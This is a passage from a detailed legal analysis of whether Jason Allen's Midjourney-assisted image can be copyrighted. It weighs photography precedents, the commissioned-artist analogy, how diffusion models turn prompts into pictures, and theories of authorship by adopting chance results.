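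This is probably the most useful passage in the case law for the Office. It requires the judge to consider where each element of a picture came from. Allen says he prompted for composition and color, which could cover some of the elements on Gorsuch's list. But he has never shown that he specified the poses or the lighting, and he kept the prompts that might have shown it.

In practice, courts are seldom so demanding with photographs. Kaiser and colleagues collect decisions in which very little creativity was enough. One concerned a dentist's before-and-after pictures of a patient's teeth. The trial court found that the dentist had taken them in five minutes and denied protection, but the Eleventh Circuit reversed, citing creative choices such as telling the patient to look at the camera and taking the pictures close up. Another court accepted a man's iPhone picture of an arrest he came across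 on a walk. A third allowed a claim to go forward over a video a woman had recorded with a phone in her purse, because she had made quick judgments about what it would pick up. Kaiser and colleagues found only two cases that went the other way, one about exact photographs of old paintings and the other about menu pictures of common Chinese dishes.

Allen could fairly ask why an iPhone photographer gets a copyright and he does not. Danny Friedmann, writing in a New York University law journal, calls this a double standard because he thinks the Copyright Office requires AI users to have a fully formed conception and total control, which painters and photographers often lack. Kaiser and colleagues see the same mismatch but would treat photographs more strictly. They think courts have become too lax about photographs and should trace each supposed creative choice to something visible in the image,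 as the Office does with AI. If courts did this, many photographers would lose protection, and Allen might be no better off.

The camera comparison fails because photographers and prompt writers decide different things. Even a careless photographer chooses where to stand and when to press the button, and those choices largely fix what the camera records. The photographer usually gets no rights in what was already there. In *Mannion v. Coors Brewing Co.*, a federal court in New York observed that a photographer could not claim originality in the face, torso and hands of the man he had photographed. Allen's position is nearly the reverse. Unlike the man with the iPhone, he thought up the scene, but he did not fix how it would look. Copyright leaves the choice of subject free for others, so it gives the least protection to the contribution Allen can most easily prove.

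### The comparison with a commissioned artist

The Copyright Office compares prompting to hiring an artist. Its AI Registration Guidance says that prompts "function more like instructions to a commissioned artist", because they identify what the user wants to see while the machine determines how to carry it out. The Office's brief describes an art collector who gives a painter general directions, looks at several attempts and accepts one, but who would not be called the painting's author.

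Allen worked much like a collector instructing a painter, but the collector is not the author partly because the painter is. The painter owns the copyright and can sell it, so a collector who wants control of the image can buy it. If a court rejects the collector's claim, the painting is still protected and the painter still has a reason to paint. Midjourney cannot own a copyright or sell one to Allen, so if he loses, nobody owns a copyright in the Midjourney Output.

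One possible conclusion is that Allen should win by default, as the only human whose creativity went into the image. Some language in the commissioning cases helps him. The Ninth Circuit's rule in *S.O.S.* applies to a person who describes a work "to an author", and Midjourney is not an author under *Thaler*. *Sarony* defines an author as the person to whom a thing owes its origin, which could also favor whoever contributed most among the people involved, even if modestly.

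The lack of a rival author removes one reason for rejecting Allen's claim, but he still needs to show that the expression came from him. Copyright law has never guaranteed that every attractive object has an author. In *Kelley*, the wildflower garden case, the artist who planted the garden was the only candidate for authorship, and he still lost. The telephone listings in *Feist* had no other author either.

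In *AI, Copyright, and Pseudo Art*, Motoarcă uses the commission comparison to argue that if courts applied their usual rules of authorship, the only candidate for the copyright in an AI-generated work would be the AI itself, and the claims of programmers and developers would fail. He doesn't recommend giving the AI the copyright, and for policy reasons would leave such works in the public domain for now. Bishop (2026), a law professor who filed a brief in *Thaler* supporting neither side, thinks the question of machine authorship is easy because only legal persons can hold property. She also told the Supreme Court that the Copyright Office had misunderstood both the law and the technology, leaving Americans unsure what they own and what they may copy.

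The comparison to commissioning an artist is therefore better as an explanation than as a precedent. It shows how a person can care a great deal about a picture, ask for changes and reject dozens of versions without working out its details. But it can't show that the law should treat those details as unowned, because in a real commission someone always owns them. The Office has to rely instead on the rule that copyright protects expression but not ideas, which applies whether or not an artist carries out the request.

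### Effort and creative decisions

Allen stresses that he entered prompts at least 624 times. The Office replies that effort is irrelevant, citing *Feist* and other cases. In *Mannion*, which Allen also cites, the court said that protection comes from a work's features, not the effort behind it. In *Meshwerks*, the Tenth Circuit said much the same of intensive, skillful and even creative labor.

These cases rule out any claim based on the hours Allen spent. But he also argues that his prompts were creative decisions, and *Feist* doesn't rule out that claim, because copyright is supposed to reward creative decisions. The Illusion of More's *USCO Issues 2nd Report on Artificial Intelligence* states his position well, which is that his prompts were deliberate steps toward an image he had in mind rather than rolls of the dice.

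Kaiser and colleagues noticed the same gap in the Office's refusal to protect the Midjourney images in Kashtanova's comic book. The Office said that courts reject "sweat of the brow", the idea that hard work alone is enough for protection. Kaiser and colleagues agree, but call this a novel application of the rule. Courts usually apply it when the claimant has worked hard on something with no expression in it, such as a telephone directory. When a photographer describes long deliberation and many attempts, courts don't usually object, and they may treat the account as evidence of a creative vision.

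*Meshwerks* also fits this part of the dispute badly. Gorsuch wrote that "we look only at the final product, not the process", but he was asking whether the models contained anything original. In Allen's case, the Office says that originality is not the issue, and it defends the Review Board for examining the "circumstances of the Work's creation". An official can't tell from the product alone whether a person or a program produced it. Allen is inconsistent too, because he accuses the Office of focusing on "output, not creative input" when his input matters only if it shows in the output.

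The Office's better response is that revising a prompt does not give the user control over the picture. It says the record contains no sign that Allen's first 623 prompts affected how Midjourney processed the 624th. In its January 2025 Copyrightability Report, part of its study of copyright and AI, the Office wrote that however often a user revises a prompt, "the final output reflects the user's acceptance of the AI system's interpretation". Allen surely learned from the earlier rounds, but what he learned could affect the picture only through what he typed next and the image he picked for variations.

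Allen decided that his singers should wear space helmets, he says he prompted for them, and they are in the picture. It would be unfair to call that mere labor, so the effort argument doesn't defeat his claim. But copyright protects only the expression of an idea, and anyone is free to paint opera singers in space helmets, so the decision gets him very little. To own more than that, he would have to trace specific expression to his prompts, such as the shape of a particular helmet or the way the singers stand around the window.

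### The "traditional elements of authorship"

Allen's remaining objection is to the test itself. The Review Board said that when a program produces a complex work from a prompt alone, the program, not the user, carries out the "traditional elements of authorship". Allen says the Copyright Office invented this phrase.

In the annual report for 1965, the Register of Copyrights wrote that the crucial question about works made with computers appeared to be whether a person had basically authored the work, with the computer as only "an assisting instrument", or whether a machine had "conceived and executed" the traditional elements of authorship. The Register's examples of those elements were literary, artistic or musical expression, and selection and arrangement.

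The Office later copied the passage into the Compendium and the AI Registration Guidance. In 2022, the examiner on Allen's application used the same terms to ask whether Midjourney had been "a mere assisting instrument" or had "conceived and executed" the picture.

Allen objects that the test is new, undefined and not law. The test is not new, since it comes from the Register's 1965 report, which predates the current Copyright Act and which the D.C. Circuit cited in *Thaler*. The claim that it is undefined is overstated, because the Register did list the elements of authorship, although the list gives little idea of how many a person has to supply. The objection that it is not law is more serious. Allen says the Office turned one official's "musings" into a legal requirement, and the Register did write the passage eleven years before Congress passed the Act that governs this case. The word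 "appears" also suggests that the Register was framing a question for later rather than answering it.

The Office replies that the Register merely restated settled law in plain terms, and that Allen would also lose under *Sarony* or *CCNV*. That may be so, but the Office's wording has changed. The Register contrasted a person using a computer as an instrument with a machine that both conceived and executed the work. A picture that a person conceives and a machine executes doesn't clearly fit either description. In its 2026 brief, the Office says that an author "must conceive and execute the expressive elements of a work", which leaves all such pictures unprotected.

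If that sentence were read literally, Andrien would also have lost, because he left the execution of his map to a printer. The Office can't mean that, since it cites his case with approval and agrees that authors need not make their works physically. "Execute" presumably means something like deciding the details of the expression, regardless of who or what then produces the object. On that reading, the Office's test is fairly close to Allen's account of *Sarony*, in which a court looks for the creative elements that the author controlled. The Office and Allen would disagree mainly about whether Allen controlled enough of them.

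A group of professors who supported Thaler at the Supreme Court called the Office's guidelines unworkable, citing Allen's 600-plus prompts as an example, according to IPWatchdog's *Professors Press SCOTUS to Affirm Copyright Protection for AI-Created Works* (2025). They added that no American case had yet granted copyright in an AI-generated work, however much a human had contributed. The number of prompts is a poor example, because a test based on control doesn't depend on how many prompts an artist writes. But the professors are right that artists can't easily tell from the guidelines how much control is enough.

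Battat suggests treating what the user contributed, how developed the prompt was and how much control the user had as questions of fact, and whether that contribution amounts to authorship as a question of law. He prefers this to a purely legal rule, which could exclude all AI-assisted works. The Office says it also decides case by case, but argues that no prompt, however detailed, could have made Allen the author of the whole Midjourney Output, because Midjourney would still have filled in major elements at random. That argument depends more on how version 2 of Midjourney worked in 2022 than on copyright law.

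## How far prompts control what an image generator draws

Midjourney released version 2 of its image generator in April 2022 and version 3 before Allen's picture won at the Colorado State Fair that August. Users of image generators have much more control today, but the judge in Colorado has to decide what Allen controlled, which depends on how a program from that period turned text into a picture.

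### From a prompt to a picture

Midjourney has not published the design of version 2. The Review Board understood it to be a diffusion model, as most image generators of the time were. A diffusion model starts from random noise, like the static on an old television, and removes it in stages until a picture is left.

Engineers train such a model on a very large collection of captioned pictures. They add noise to each picture, a little at a time, until only static remains. They then train a neural network to reverse the process by estimating which part of a noisy picture is noise, using the caption as a guide. Once trained, the network can start from pure static and a new caption and produce a picture that matches the caption.

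A separate network called a text encoder converts the user's prompt into lists of numbers. Words that go with similar pictures get similar numbers, so "soprano" is close to "opera singer" and far from "tractor". In programs of that period, the numbers captured associations well and grammar poorly.

The program then fills a grid with noise, random values that it calculates from a single number called the seed. The same seed always gives the same noise. If the user doesn't set a seed, the program picks one.

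Removing the noise usually takes a few dozen stages. At each stage the network estimates the noise twice, once with the prompt and once without it. If *a* is the estimate without the prompt and *b* the estimate with it, the program typically uses *a* + *w*(*b* − *a*), where *w* is a setting called the guidance strength. When *w* is 1, the result is *b*. Stable Diffusion, an open generator released in 2022, normally used a value of about 7, which multiplies the prompt's effect on the estimate by about seven. Higher values make the picture match the prompt more closely, but values that are too high make it garish and distorted.

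The early stages of image generation mostly settle the layout, and the later ones add texture and detail. If the early stages put a large bright disc in the middle of the frame, the later ones can turn it into a window or a moon, but rarely move it.

With a prompt like the ones Allen describes, the text would determine that the picture contains women in Victorian dresses, roughly what colors it has, and that it looks like a painting. The noise would largely determine where each woman stands and which way she faces. What a Victorian dress looks like, how its folds hang and how light comes through a window would come from patterns the model learned from its training pictures. This division can change with the prompt. If the user adds "seen from behind", the direction the women face depends more on the text and less on the noise.

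The randomness in this process comes mainly from the seed, which determines the starting noise. Running the same prompt with the same seed on the same version produces the same picture or nearly the same one. Midjourney lets users set the seed, but Allen never said which settings he used, so it is unclear whether he ever kept the noise constant while he changed the words. If he did, he could see fairly clearly what each change of wording did, but if the noise changed every time, he had to separate the effect of the wording from the effect of the new noise.

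Fixing the seed is useful for experiments, but it gives the user little control over the picture because the user types a number without knowing what layout it will lead to.

### Midjourney's own instructions

The U.S. Copyright Office based its view of Midjourney largon the company's public documentation, which is in the administrative record. In it, Midjourney tells users to concentrate on the main concepts and lists details they might mention, such as the medium (photo or painting), the lighting (soft or ambient) and the composition (portrait or headshot). The Office argues that even a combination of such details, like soft light, muted color and a sedate mood, is an idea that could lead to many different pictures.

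In Midjourney's list, "composition" means something like asking for a headshot, while a painter uses the word for the placement of everything in the frame. Allen told the examiner that his prompts covered composition. If he meant it in Midjourney's sense, he was claiming much less than he seemed to be.

The documentation also advises against very long prompts and warns that "anything you leave out will be randomized". In its best-known example, a user who asks for a party with "no cake" will probably get a cake. The word "cake" makes a cake more likely to appear, and the "no" has little effect, partly because people seldom write captions about what a picture doesn't contain.

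The cake example is weaker evidence than it looks, because Midjourney has a separate setting for excluding things, and someone who knows the program can use it to get a picture of a party without cake. The example shows that Midjourney did not process instructions the way a person would, but a user can learn to control a program that doesn't understand English.

The Office relied on this documentation in its 2023 decisions, when Midjourney had reached version 5, and does not say in its brief whether the advice was meant for version 2. This probably doesn't weaken the Office's argument, since later versions generally followed prompts better. A more serious limitation is that the documentation is advice for ordinary customers, who mostly want an attractive picture without much trouble, so it is poor evidence of what a persistent user could achieve with a long prompt.

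Allen cites Midjourney's documentation too, and a guide by the company Harpa.AI, to show that prompting takes skill. He draws from them the advice to be specific, use adjectives, name artistic styles, refine the prompt after each result and experiment with word order. According to his complaint, a prompt that mentions a cat and then the sunny windowsill it is sitting on is treated very differently from one that starts with the windowsill.

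But both prompts describe the same scene, so if changing the order alters the picture a great deal, the picture depends on features of the wording that have little to do with what the user means. A user might learn from experience which version works better. That is a skill, but it is closer to learning the quirks of a tool than to deciding where the cat's tail goes.

### The bunny, the owls and the hologram

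The record also includes some prompts with the pictures they produced. The U.S. Copyright Office discusses three of these pairs in detail in its brief. One comes from Midjourney's documentation, and the other two from the Office's correspondence about *Zarya of the Dawn*, Kashtanova's comic book.

The prompt "white bunny with low ears, rainbow background, love, cute, happy" produced four pictures. They share the general concept, but the bunny, angle, pose, floor, lighting and rainbow pattern all differ. The Office points out that the ears stand up in several of the pictures, one bunny has only one ear, and not all of them look happy. Midjourney filled in what the user had left out and failed to produce some of what the user had asked for. The ears are the worse result for Allen, because he would need to have controlled visual details of that kind, and here a user plainly asked for one and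 mostly didn't get it.

The program made twelve pictures from the prompt "celadon owl pitcher" (celadon is a pale green ceramic glaze). All twelve show a green ceramic pitcher shaped like an owl, as the prompt asked, but the shape of the pitcher, the shade of green and the color of the owl's eyes vary widely.

This is the most useful of the examples because it distinguishes how well a program follows a prompt from how much of the image the prompt specifies. The parties tend to treat these as the same thing. A better image generator would have given the bunnies low ears, but it would still have had to supply the owl's eyes, since the user never described them.

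The third prompt is longer and describes an elderly white woman named Raya, with curly hair, who is a hologram inside a Star Trek spaceship. The Office says the picture shows a generic science-fiction setting and that the woman isn't elderly. It attributes the viewscreen, and what appears on it, to Midjourney. This prompt comes closest to the kind Allen describes, and the result shows that extra detail did not guarantee that Midjourney would follow the prompt. But one picture can't show how much the results would have varied between attempts. Kashtanova described going through "hundreds or thousands of descriptive prompts", and if this was one of them, it may have been an early try.

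None of these prompts is Allen's, and the first two are far simpler than what he says he wrote, which included about ten kinds of instruction, from the type of scene to how lifelike it should be. Nobody would expect three words to determine a picture. The Office also chose which examples to discuss, so they show what can happen with Midjourney but not how often it happens.

In 2022, someone could fairly easily have tested how far Allen's final prompt controlled the picture by running it a dozen times on version 2, with different noise each time, and noting what stayed the same. If a large round window appeared in the center of all twelve pictures, and disappeared when the tester deleted the words about it, that would be strong evidence that Allen's text had produced it. If the singers changed places every time, the text had not determined their positions.

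The Office could not compare the final prompt with the picture, because Allen would not disclose it. However, Midjourney returned four pictures for every prompt, which amounted to a small version of the test. Allen's last prompt therefore produced three pictures besides the one he chose for variations. If all four had the same arrangement of window and figures, his case would be much stronger. The Office's brief reproduces only the Midjourney Output and the finished Work, and Allen's complaint does not describe the other pictures.

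As a fallback, the Office argues that even a very detailed prompt would have left major elements to Midjourney. This argument doesn't depend on the examples, and it is hard to deny, since no prompt of reasonable length could specify every fold in a dress. It is a good reason to think Allen did not author everything in the Midjourney Output.

On one page of its brief, the Copyright Office says that outside forces "mostly" determine the expressive elements, but on another it attributes "all or nearly all" of the expression to the noise and the model. The evidence supports the first statement better. A long prompt that worked might have determined a few visual details, and those would matter if the judge thinks Allen can own the copyright in whatever he can trace to his own words.

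### What Allen could learn from 624 rounds

Allen responds to the claim that he lacked control by saying that he learned to steer Midjourney. In his complaint, he says that he tested the program extensively and noted how each word and its position in the prompt affected the result. He learned when the program focused on part of his instructions and when it ignored them, and he developed a "writing technique" to get it to include everything. He also describes his decisions as choosing paths through "latent space", the mathematical space in which a model represents possible pictures.

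Much of this is believable, since someone who has tried hundreds of prompts will usually get closer to what they want than a beginner will. But Allen's own account also includes a good deal of evidence that he did not control the image. He says that Midjourney "simply executed" his guidance, yet he also says that it had not even considered some of his instructions. He compares it to a cameraman who keeps failing to capture the shot until the frustrated director replaces him. In that comparison, the director does not control the footage despite giving plenty of instructions.

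Allen adds that if Midjourney's training data had been different, he would have kept revising until he got the image he wanted. Suppose he had done so with two models trained on different pictures. Both might eventually have produced opera singers in space helmets in front of a round window, and he might have been satisfied with either image. But the faces and the folds in the dresses would have differed, and probably the arrangement of the figures too. His persistence would account for what the two images had in common, most of which would be what the Office calls ideas.

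The Office answered that the first 623 prompts had no visible effect on how Midjourney processed the 624th. This is almost certainly correct about the software, because a diffusion model does not change as a person uses it, and a new text prompt starts again from noise. But the answer doesn't fully address Allen's argument, because he says that he himself learned from the earlier prompts.

The Office goes slightly too far when it says that at each stage Allen could only accept a whole image or reject it and try again. The variations feature, which he used to get his last four pictures, carried visual information from one picture to the next, so the Midjourney Output did not come from the text alone. But the feature gave him only crude control, since he could ask for more pictures like a given one but not for the same picture with the window lower or one singer turned to the left.

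It also matters whether Allen used his prompts to steer Midjourney toward the picture he wanted or searched its output until he found one he liked. A person who looks through about 2,500 pictures has a good chance of finding an excellent one even if the prompts barely improve. If Allen was steering, his later grids should have looked more and more like each other and like the final picture, but neither his complaint nor the Office's brief describes how the grids changed. Stephens, a copyright blogger, similarly argues that Allen may have gotten what he had in mind or may have eventually settled for a picture Midjourney led him to. Allen's statement that he was "somewhat satisfied" suggests some of both.

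According to The Illusion of More, the Office's January 2025 Copyrightability Report treats generative AI as a "roll of the dice". Loaded dice would be a fairer comparison, because Allen's prompts made some pictures far more likely than others, and chance determined which of the likely pictures he got.

Some of Allen's supporters say that control is the wrong test. Lee argues in *Prompting Progress* that the Office now expects authors to have sufficient control, avoid random elements, predict the final work and dictate its specific results, and that the law requires none of this.

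Lee has a strong point about prediction. A user who reruns the same prompt with the same seed can predict the picture almost perfectly the second time, but has no more control over its details than before. Managing IP's *Why there’s hope for AI users after Midjourney ruling* suggested, after the Office's decision on Kashtanova's comic, that images might deserve copyright if they came from a tool with predictable results. But predictability alone shouldn't be enough for copyright, and it shouldn't be required either, since watercolorists can't fully predict what wet paint will do.

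Lee's objection to the Office's treatment of randomness is less convincing. The Office's brief says that randomness does not itself prevent registration, and that the Office uses the randomness in Midjourney's images as evidence of where the expression came from. That is reasonable, because if the same three words lead to twelve different owls, something other than the words caused the differences.

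### Newer generators and the limits of a 2022 record

In a footnote to its brief, the Office says that the case does not concern newer models, released in early 2025, that offer some ability to edit images step by step in plain English. The Office cites *No elephants*, an article by Ethan Mollick, a business school professor. The title refers to a problem similar to the cake problem, in which older generators tended to draw elephants when asked for a room without them.

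When a user asks for a change, newer models work from the previous picture and the user's earlier requests as well as the new one. A user can ask for a lower window and get roughly the same scene with the window lower, though the program may redraw other parts of the picture and change details nobody mentioned. Earlier instructions can now directly affect later pictures, whereas the Office found no sign that they did in Allen's case.

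Midjourney users had gained some of this control before 2025. On September 5, 2023, the day the Review Board issued its final refusal, Midjourney released a feature that regenerates one selected area of a picture and leaves the rest unchanged. Version 6, released in December 2023, followed prompts more literally. In August 2024 the company combined its editing tools in a web editor. Users can now upload a picture as a guide, adjust how strongly it influences the result, copy the style of another picture, or keep a character looking much the same from one image to the next. Other programs accept a rough sketch or a stick figure in the desired pose and generate a picture that follows it.

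Only some of these features would help a user claim authorship. A fixed seed makes a picture repeatable without adding any decisions about how it should look. A style reference mostly transfers a general look, which is close to an idea, and the picture it comes from may be somebody else's. A sketch is much better evidence because it fixes outlines and positions that anyone can find in the finished image. In *Meshwerks*, the Tenth Circuit listed pose, positioning and background among the elements a photographer can own.

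Editing one region at a time is harder to classify. The user decides where a change goes and what to keep, but the program still draws whatever fills the selected area. The Copyright Office has registered at least one picture made this way, so it evidently thinks such editing can amount to authorship.

Improvements in following prompts give users less control over the picture than one might expect. Developers usually test image generators by checking whether the objects, colors, numbers and positions in a prompt appear in the picture. A program that does well on such a test would probably get the bunny's ears right, but it could also score perfectly on "celadon owl pitcher" while drawing a different owl in each of twelve pictures.

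The Office's general view of prompting was also based on the systems available at the time. Jenner & Block's *US Copyright Office Issues Report on Copyrightability of Works Incorporating AI-Generated Material* explains that the January 2025 report considered how those systems performed. The Office noted that their outputs may not fully match the prompt, may contain things the user did not ask for, and may differ each time for the same prompt, even a detailed or much-revised one. It concluded that prompts to the systems then widely available did not give users enough control. The models in the footnote came out within a few months of the report.

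A decision about Allen's picture may not settle cases about pictures made with newer tools. If Judge Martínez upholds the refusal because prompts to version 2 gave Allen too little control, someone who made a picture in 2026 with sketches and regional edits can argue that the facts are different, and the Office's footnote would support that argument. A ruling that Allen authored the Midjourney Output would probably affect more cases, because anyone with better tools could argue that they had more control than he did.

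However, part of the Office's argument does not depend on which software is used. "Make the window larger" is still an instruction in words, and the program still determines exactly what the larger window looks like. A person who gives 200 such instructions has settled many more details than Allen has shown he did, but a court would still have to decide whether each instruction was specific enough to be expression or only supplied another idea.

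## Whether choosing a machine's result makes it one's own

Allen argues that artists may claim the results of chance as their own, and he applies this to the parts of the Midjourney Output that his prompts did not determine. On this view he didn't need to plan the folds of the dresses, because he saw them, liked them and accepted the image that contained them.

According to IPWatchdog, Allen writes in his motion that "unintentional and unforeseen results are a cornerstone of copyrightable works" and that courts look for a spark of creativity and do not "police methods". Thaler, who has the same attorney, makes a similar argument about policing methods of creation in his *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*. Friedmann also criticizes the Copyright Office for overlooking how unpredictable creative work is.

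The U.S. Copyright Office replies that randomness matters only as a sign of who made the expression. Both sides therefore accept that an artist can own the copyright in an accidental result. They disagree about whether choosing an image can make a person the author of expression that came from somewhere else. People who commented on the Office's AI study disagreed about similar questions. The Office wrote in its Copyrightability Report that the vast majority opposed copyright for material generated wholly by AI, but that they differed on how much human contribution would be enough.

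### The clap of thunder in *Alfred Bell*

Allen takes the word "adopt" from *Alfred Bell & Co. v. Catalda Fine Arts*, a 1951 Second Circuit decision. Bell sold mezzotint engravings of old paintings that were in the public domain. To make a mezzotint, an engraver roughens a metal plate so that it prints solid black, then scrapes parts of it smooth to create the lighter areas. Catalda sold color lithographs of Bell's engravings and argued that Bell's copyrights were invalid.

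The court upheld the copyrights. It compared engraving to translation and held that the prints were distinct versions of the paintings and originated with the engravers. It also cited evidence that the engravers had not tried to imitate the paintings exactly.

Judge Jerome Frank then added that the copyrights would be valid even if the differences were unintentional. A copyist's bad eyesight, poor muscle control or shock at a clap of thunder might change the picture, and the copyist "may adopt it as his and copyright it". In a footnote, Frank retold Plutarch's story of a painter who could not get the foam at a horse's mouth right and angrily threw a sponge at the picture, which produced the effect he wanted.

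Allen reads the passage as a general rule that an artist can select and adopt results entirely outside the artist's control. The Office calls the passage dictum, a remark the court didn't need to decide the case, and cites a New York federal court that also called it dictum in 1995. The Office seems right, because the engravers had worked deliberately. But the Second Circuit's decisions don't bind a judge in Colorado, so it matters more whether Frank's reasoning is persuasive.

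Much of an artist's work is unintended, and courts would have great difficulty separating the intended strokes from the unintended ones. The Second Circuit noticed this problem in *Chamberlin v. Uris Sales* (1945) and left open whether originality requires intention. The Copyright Office says that this question does not arise in Allen's case.

The Office's better reply is that Frank's engraver adopts a slip of his own hand, even though thunder caused it. The Office concludes that people can adopt their own accidents but not expression that someone or something else produced. It compares Allen to the builder in *M.G.B. Homes*, who approved a contractor's drawings, and to the gardener in *Kelley*, who cultivated natural beauty.

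Allen could fairly object that a jerk of the hand involves no more artistic judgment than a random number does. If an artist can become the author of the jerk's result by adopting it, it isn't obvious why adopting the result of Midjourney's random noise should be different. He could add that nobody else authored the Midjourney Output, so he is not taking credit for another person's work.

The difference in scale is a good answer to this objection. Frank was describing a change to a picture that the engraver had otherwise made, and Plutarch's painter had already painted the horse when he threw the sponge. Midjourney's randomness extends beyond a few such details, as the twelve owl pitchers showed. *Alfred Bell* would help Allen more if he could show that he specified most of the image and chance supplied only the rest.

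### Photographs of unplanned moments

Allen also relies on photography, where luck is common. In *Harney v. Sony Pictures Television*, Donald Harney photographed a man leaving a Boston church with his daughter on his shoulders. The man, who called himself Clark Rockefeller, later abducted her and turned out to be an impostor. Sony recreated the photograph with actors for a television film about him. The First Circuit ruled for Sony in 2013 because the two images shared little that Harney's copyright protected.

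Allen cites *Harney* to argue that there is no such thing as "too much random chance" in a photograph. He says a photographer's choice of timing is creative even though it "includes complete chance". The Office answers that the holding had nothing to do with timing. The language Allen quotes comes from a footnote in which the court said the case did not involve an unusual moment that a photographer captured by luck.

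The result in *Harney* also weakens Allen's case. Harney was lucky that the man became notorious, but the court held that his copyright did not cover the piggyback pose, the clothes, the things the pair carried, or the church against a bright blue sky. He had found and photographed these things, and choosing them did not make them his. Still, he owned the copyright in the photograph itself, and the court did not suggest that luck would have deprived him of it.

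In *Mannion v. Coors Brewing Company*, a New York trial judge, Kaplan (2005), gave a fuller account of what a photographer can own. Jonathan Mannion had photographed the basketball star Kevin Garnett from below, against a cloudy sky, for a magazine. An advertising agency used an altered copy, with permission, in a proposal for a Coors beer billboard. The final billboard used a similar photograph of another model, and Mannion sued. Kaplan found that Mannion's photograph was original but left a jury to decide whether the billboard was too similar.

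Kaplan distinguished three ways a photograph can be original. Rendition covers choices such as angle, light and exposure. Timing means catching the right moment, and creation of the subject means arranging the scene. Originality in rendition or timing protects the image but leaves others free to photograph the same thing. A photographer who creates the scene can often stop others from recreating it.

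Timing is the most promising category for Allen. Kaplan's example is Thomas Mangelsen's *Catch of the Day*, a photograph of a salmon that appears to be leaping into a brown bear's open mouth. Mangelsen controlled neither animal. Kaplan also discussed *Pagano v. Chas. Beseler Co.*, in which the court praised a photographer for catching passersby and a traffic policeman in artistic positions on the street outside the New York Public Library. Those positions were accidents, at least from the photographer's point of view, and he got credit for recognizing them.

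*Mannion* helps Allen in another way, which the Office does not discuss in its brief. Mannion had told Garnett to wear plain clothes and as much jewelry as possible, and to look "chilled out". These instructions are about as general as a prompt. The defendants argued that Garnett had chosen the actual clothes, jewelry and pose, so Mannion could not claim them. Kaplan disagreed, because Mannion had orchestrated the scene "even if he did not plan every detail" and then decided to capture it. He added that the originality lay in the whole image, not in each item.

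The Office instead cites Kaplan's remark that Garnett's face, torso and hands did not originate with Mannion. This is a fair point about the limits of Mannion's copyright, but it doesn't answer the passage about orchestration. A better answer is that Mannion also took the picture. If he had found Garnett already dressed and posed, he would still have chosen the angle and the light. Mangelsen and the photographer in *Pagano* made similar choices. In Allen's case, Midjourney supplied the angle and the light unless his prompts specified them, so a court that set aside what he found might have very little left to protect.

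### The shell on the beach

In a footnote to his motion, Allen concedes that choosing a shell at the beach "may not make one the owner of that individual shell". The U.S. Copyright Office quotes this as a sign that he accepts its principle. Allen presumably means that choosing the shell would not give anyone a copyright in its shape, since a person who picks up a shell can often keep the shell itself.

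The concession accompanies an argument that the Work reflected Allen's conception in many ways, including its tone and era. That argument suggests how he can distinguish the Midjourney Output from the shell, which was on the beach before anyone wanted it. The Output did not exist until Allen described a scene, and he kept revising the description until he got an image he accepted.

This difference is real, but it may not be enough. A pearl farmer puts an irritant into each oyster, waits, opens 2,500 of them and keeps the best pearl. The pearl would not exist without the farmer, and the farmer may have very good taste, but he did not design its shape. Allen can reply that he asked for opera singers, while a farmer can't choose what an oyster makes. That is true, but it relies on his prompts again. Selection adds little to his case unless the prompts had already put some of his own expression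 into the image.

Without such a limit, adoption would make even the art collector in the Office's comparison an author. Allen doesn't claim this, and his footnote suggests he sees the problem.

### Automatic cameras, poured paint and found objects

A wildlife photographer can fasten a camera to a tree, set it to take a picture when something moves, and go home. Suppose that a month later the camera holds 5,000 pictures, and one shows a leopard drinking. The leopard's movement triggered the camera, and the photographer found the good picture only afterward.

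The Office refuses to register works by a machine that runs "randomly or automatically" without creative input from a human author, a rule quoted in the *Thaler* opinion as it appears in Picker's casebook *Copyright* (2025). The photographer's preparation counts as creative input. The Office's Copyrightability Report explained that copyright in a nature photograph rests mainly on the photographer's choices of angle, location, speed and exposure, and on later editing. Those choices affect all 5,000 pictures, so the photographer doesn't need to rely on having picked the one of the leopard.

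The case is harder if the camera tumbles down a hill and takes pictures at random. Nobody chooses the angle or the moment, and the owner only picks the most beautiful frame. The owner would get a copyright under Allen's adoption argument but not under the Office's reasoning. The Office's answer seems more consistent with *Feist*, which limits protection to what originates with the author, but it is a little uncomfortable because a person could hardly tell the picture from an ordinary copyrighted photograph.

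Authorship is much easier to establish for poured paint. Morrison Foerster's *Copyright Office Denies Claim to Copyright in Generative AI Images* points out that Jackson Pollock could not predict exactly what shapes his paint would make on the canvas. But people can control things they cannot predict. The National Law Review notes that Allen worked like many artists, who turn small random acts into integral parts of their work, and suggests that some readers may find the Office's view of repeated prompting hard to accept.

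Pollock chose each color, decided where to pour it and poured it himself. He could look at the canvas after each layer and add paint to one corner. Allen had much less control, because he could respond to what he saw only by asking for a new set of whole pictures. The Copyright Office made much the same comparison in its report.

Found objects are the purest case of adoption. In 1917 Marcel Duchamp submitted a factory-made urinal to an exhibition under the title *Fountain*, which many critics now consider one of the most important artworks of the twentieth century. Duchamp's choice was creative, but it would not have given him a copyright in the urinal's shape. The Office's Compendium likewise rules out claims in driftwood shaped and smoothed by the ocean. The Illusion of More compares "authorship by adoption", the report's term for Allen's theory, to claiming copyright in a work one finds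 rather than creates.

Allen may deserve credit as an artist for recognizing a good image among thousands, as Duchamp does for seeing what a urinal could mean in a gallery. But if that recognition is all Allen contributed, copyright probably doesn't protect the image.

### How much information one choice conveys

Information theory offers a rough measure of Allen's choice in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. Allen's 624 rounds of four images make 2,496 in all, and picking one of them, if all are equally likely, conveys log₂ 2,496, or about 11.3 bits. His later choice among four variations adds two more. Even a small picture file contains hundreds of thousands of bits, which might suggest that Allen contributed almost nothing.

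The number of bits does not measure authorship, so that conclusion would be wrong. A photographer who shoots 20 frames a second for two minutes has 2,400 pictures, and choosing the best one conveys about 11.2 bits. Few people would call the photographer's contribution trivial for that reason. A screen of random static contains an enormous amount of information but has no author.

Allen also changed his prompts between rounds, so what he disliked in one round could influence the next, but the calculation treats the 2,496 images as a fixed set. The 11.3-bit figure leaves out everything he conveyed in words. It also treats him as equally likely to choose any of the images, although he probably found the later ones much closer to what he wanted. A court would still have to ask which visible features of the picture came from Allen, which can't be determined from the number of images.

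### Choosing one image and arranging several

Copyright law protects some acts of selection. The Copyright Act defines a compilation as a work formed by collecting existing materials and selecting, coordinating or arranging them in an original way. An editor who chooses 50 old poems for an anthology can own the copyright in that selection and arrangement, even though anyone may reprint the individual poems.

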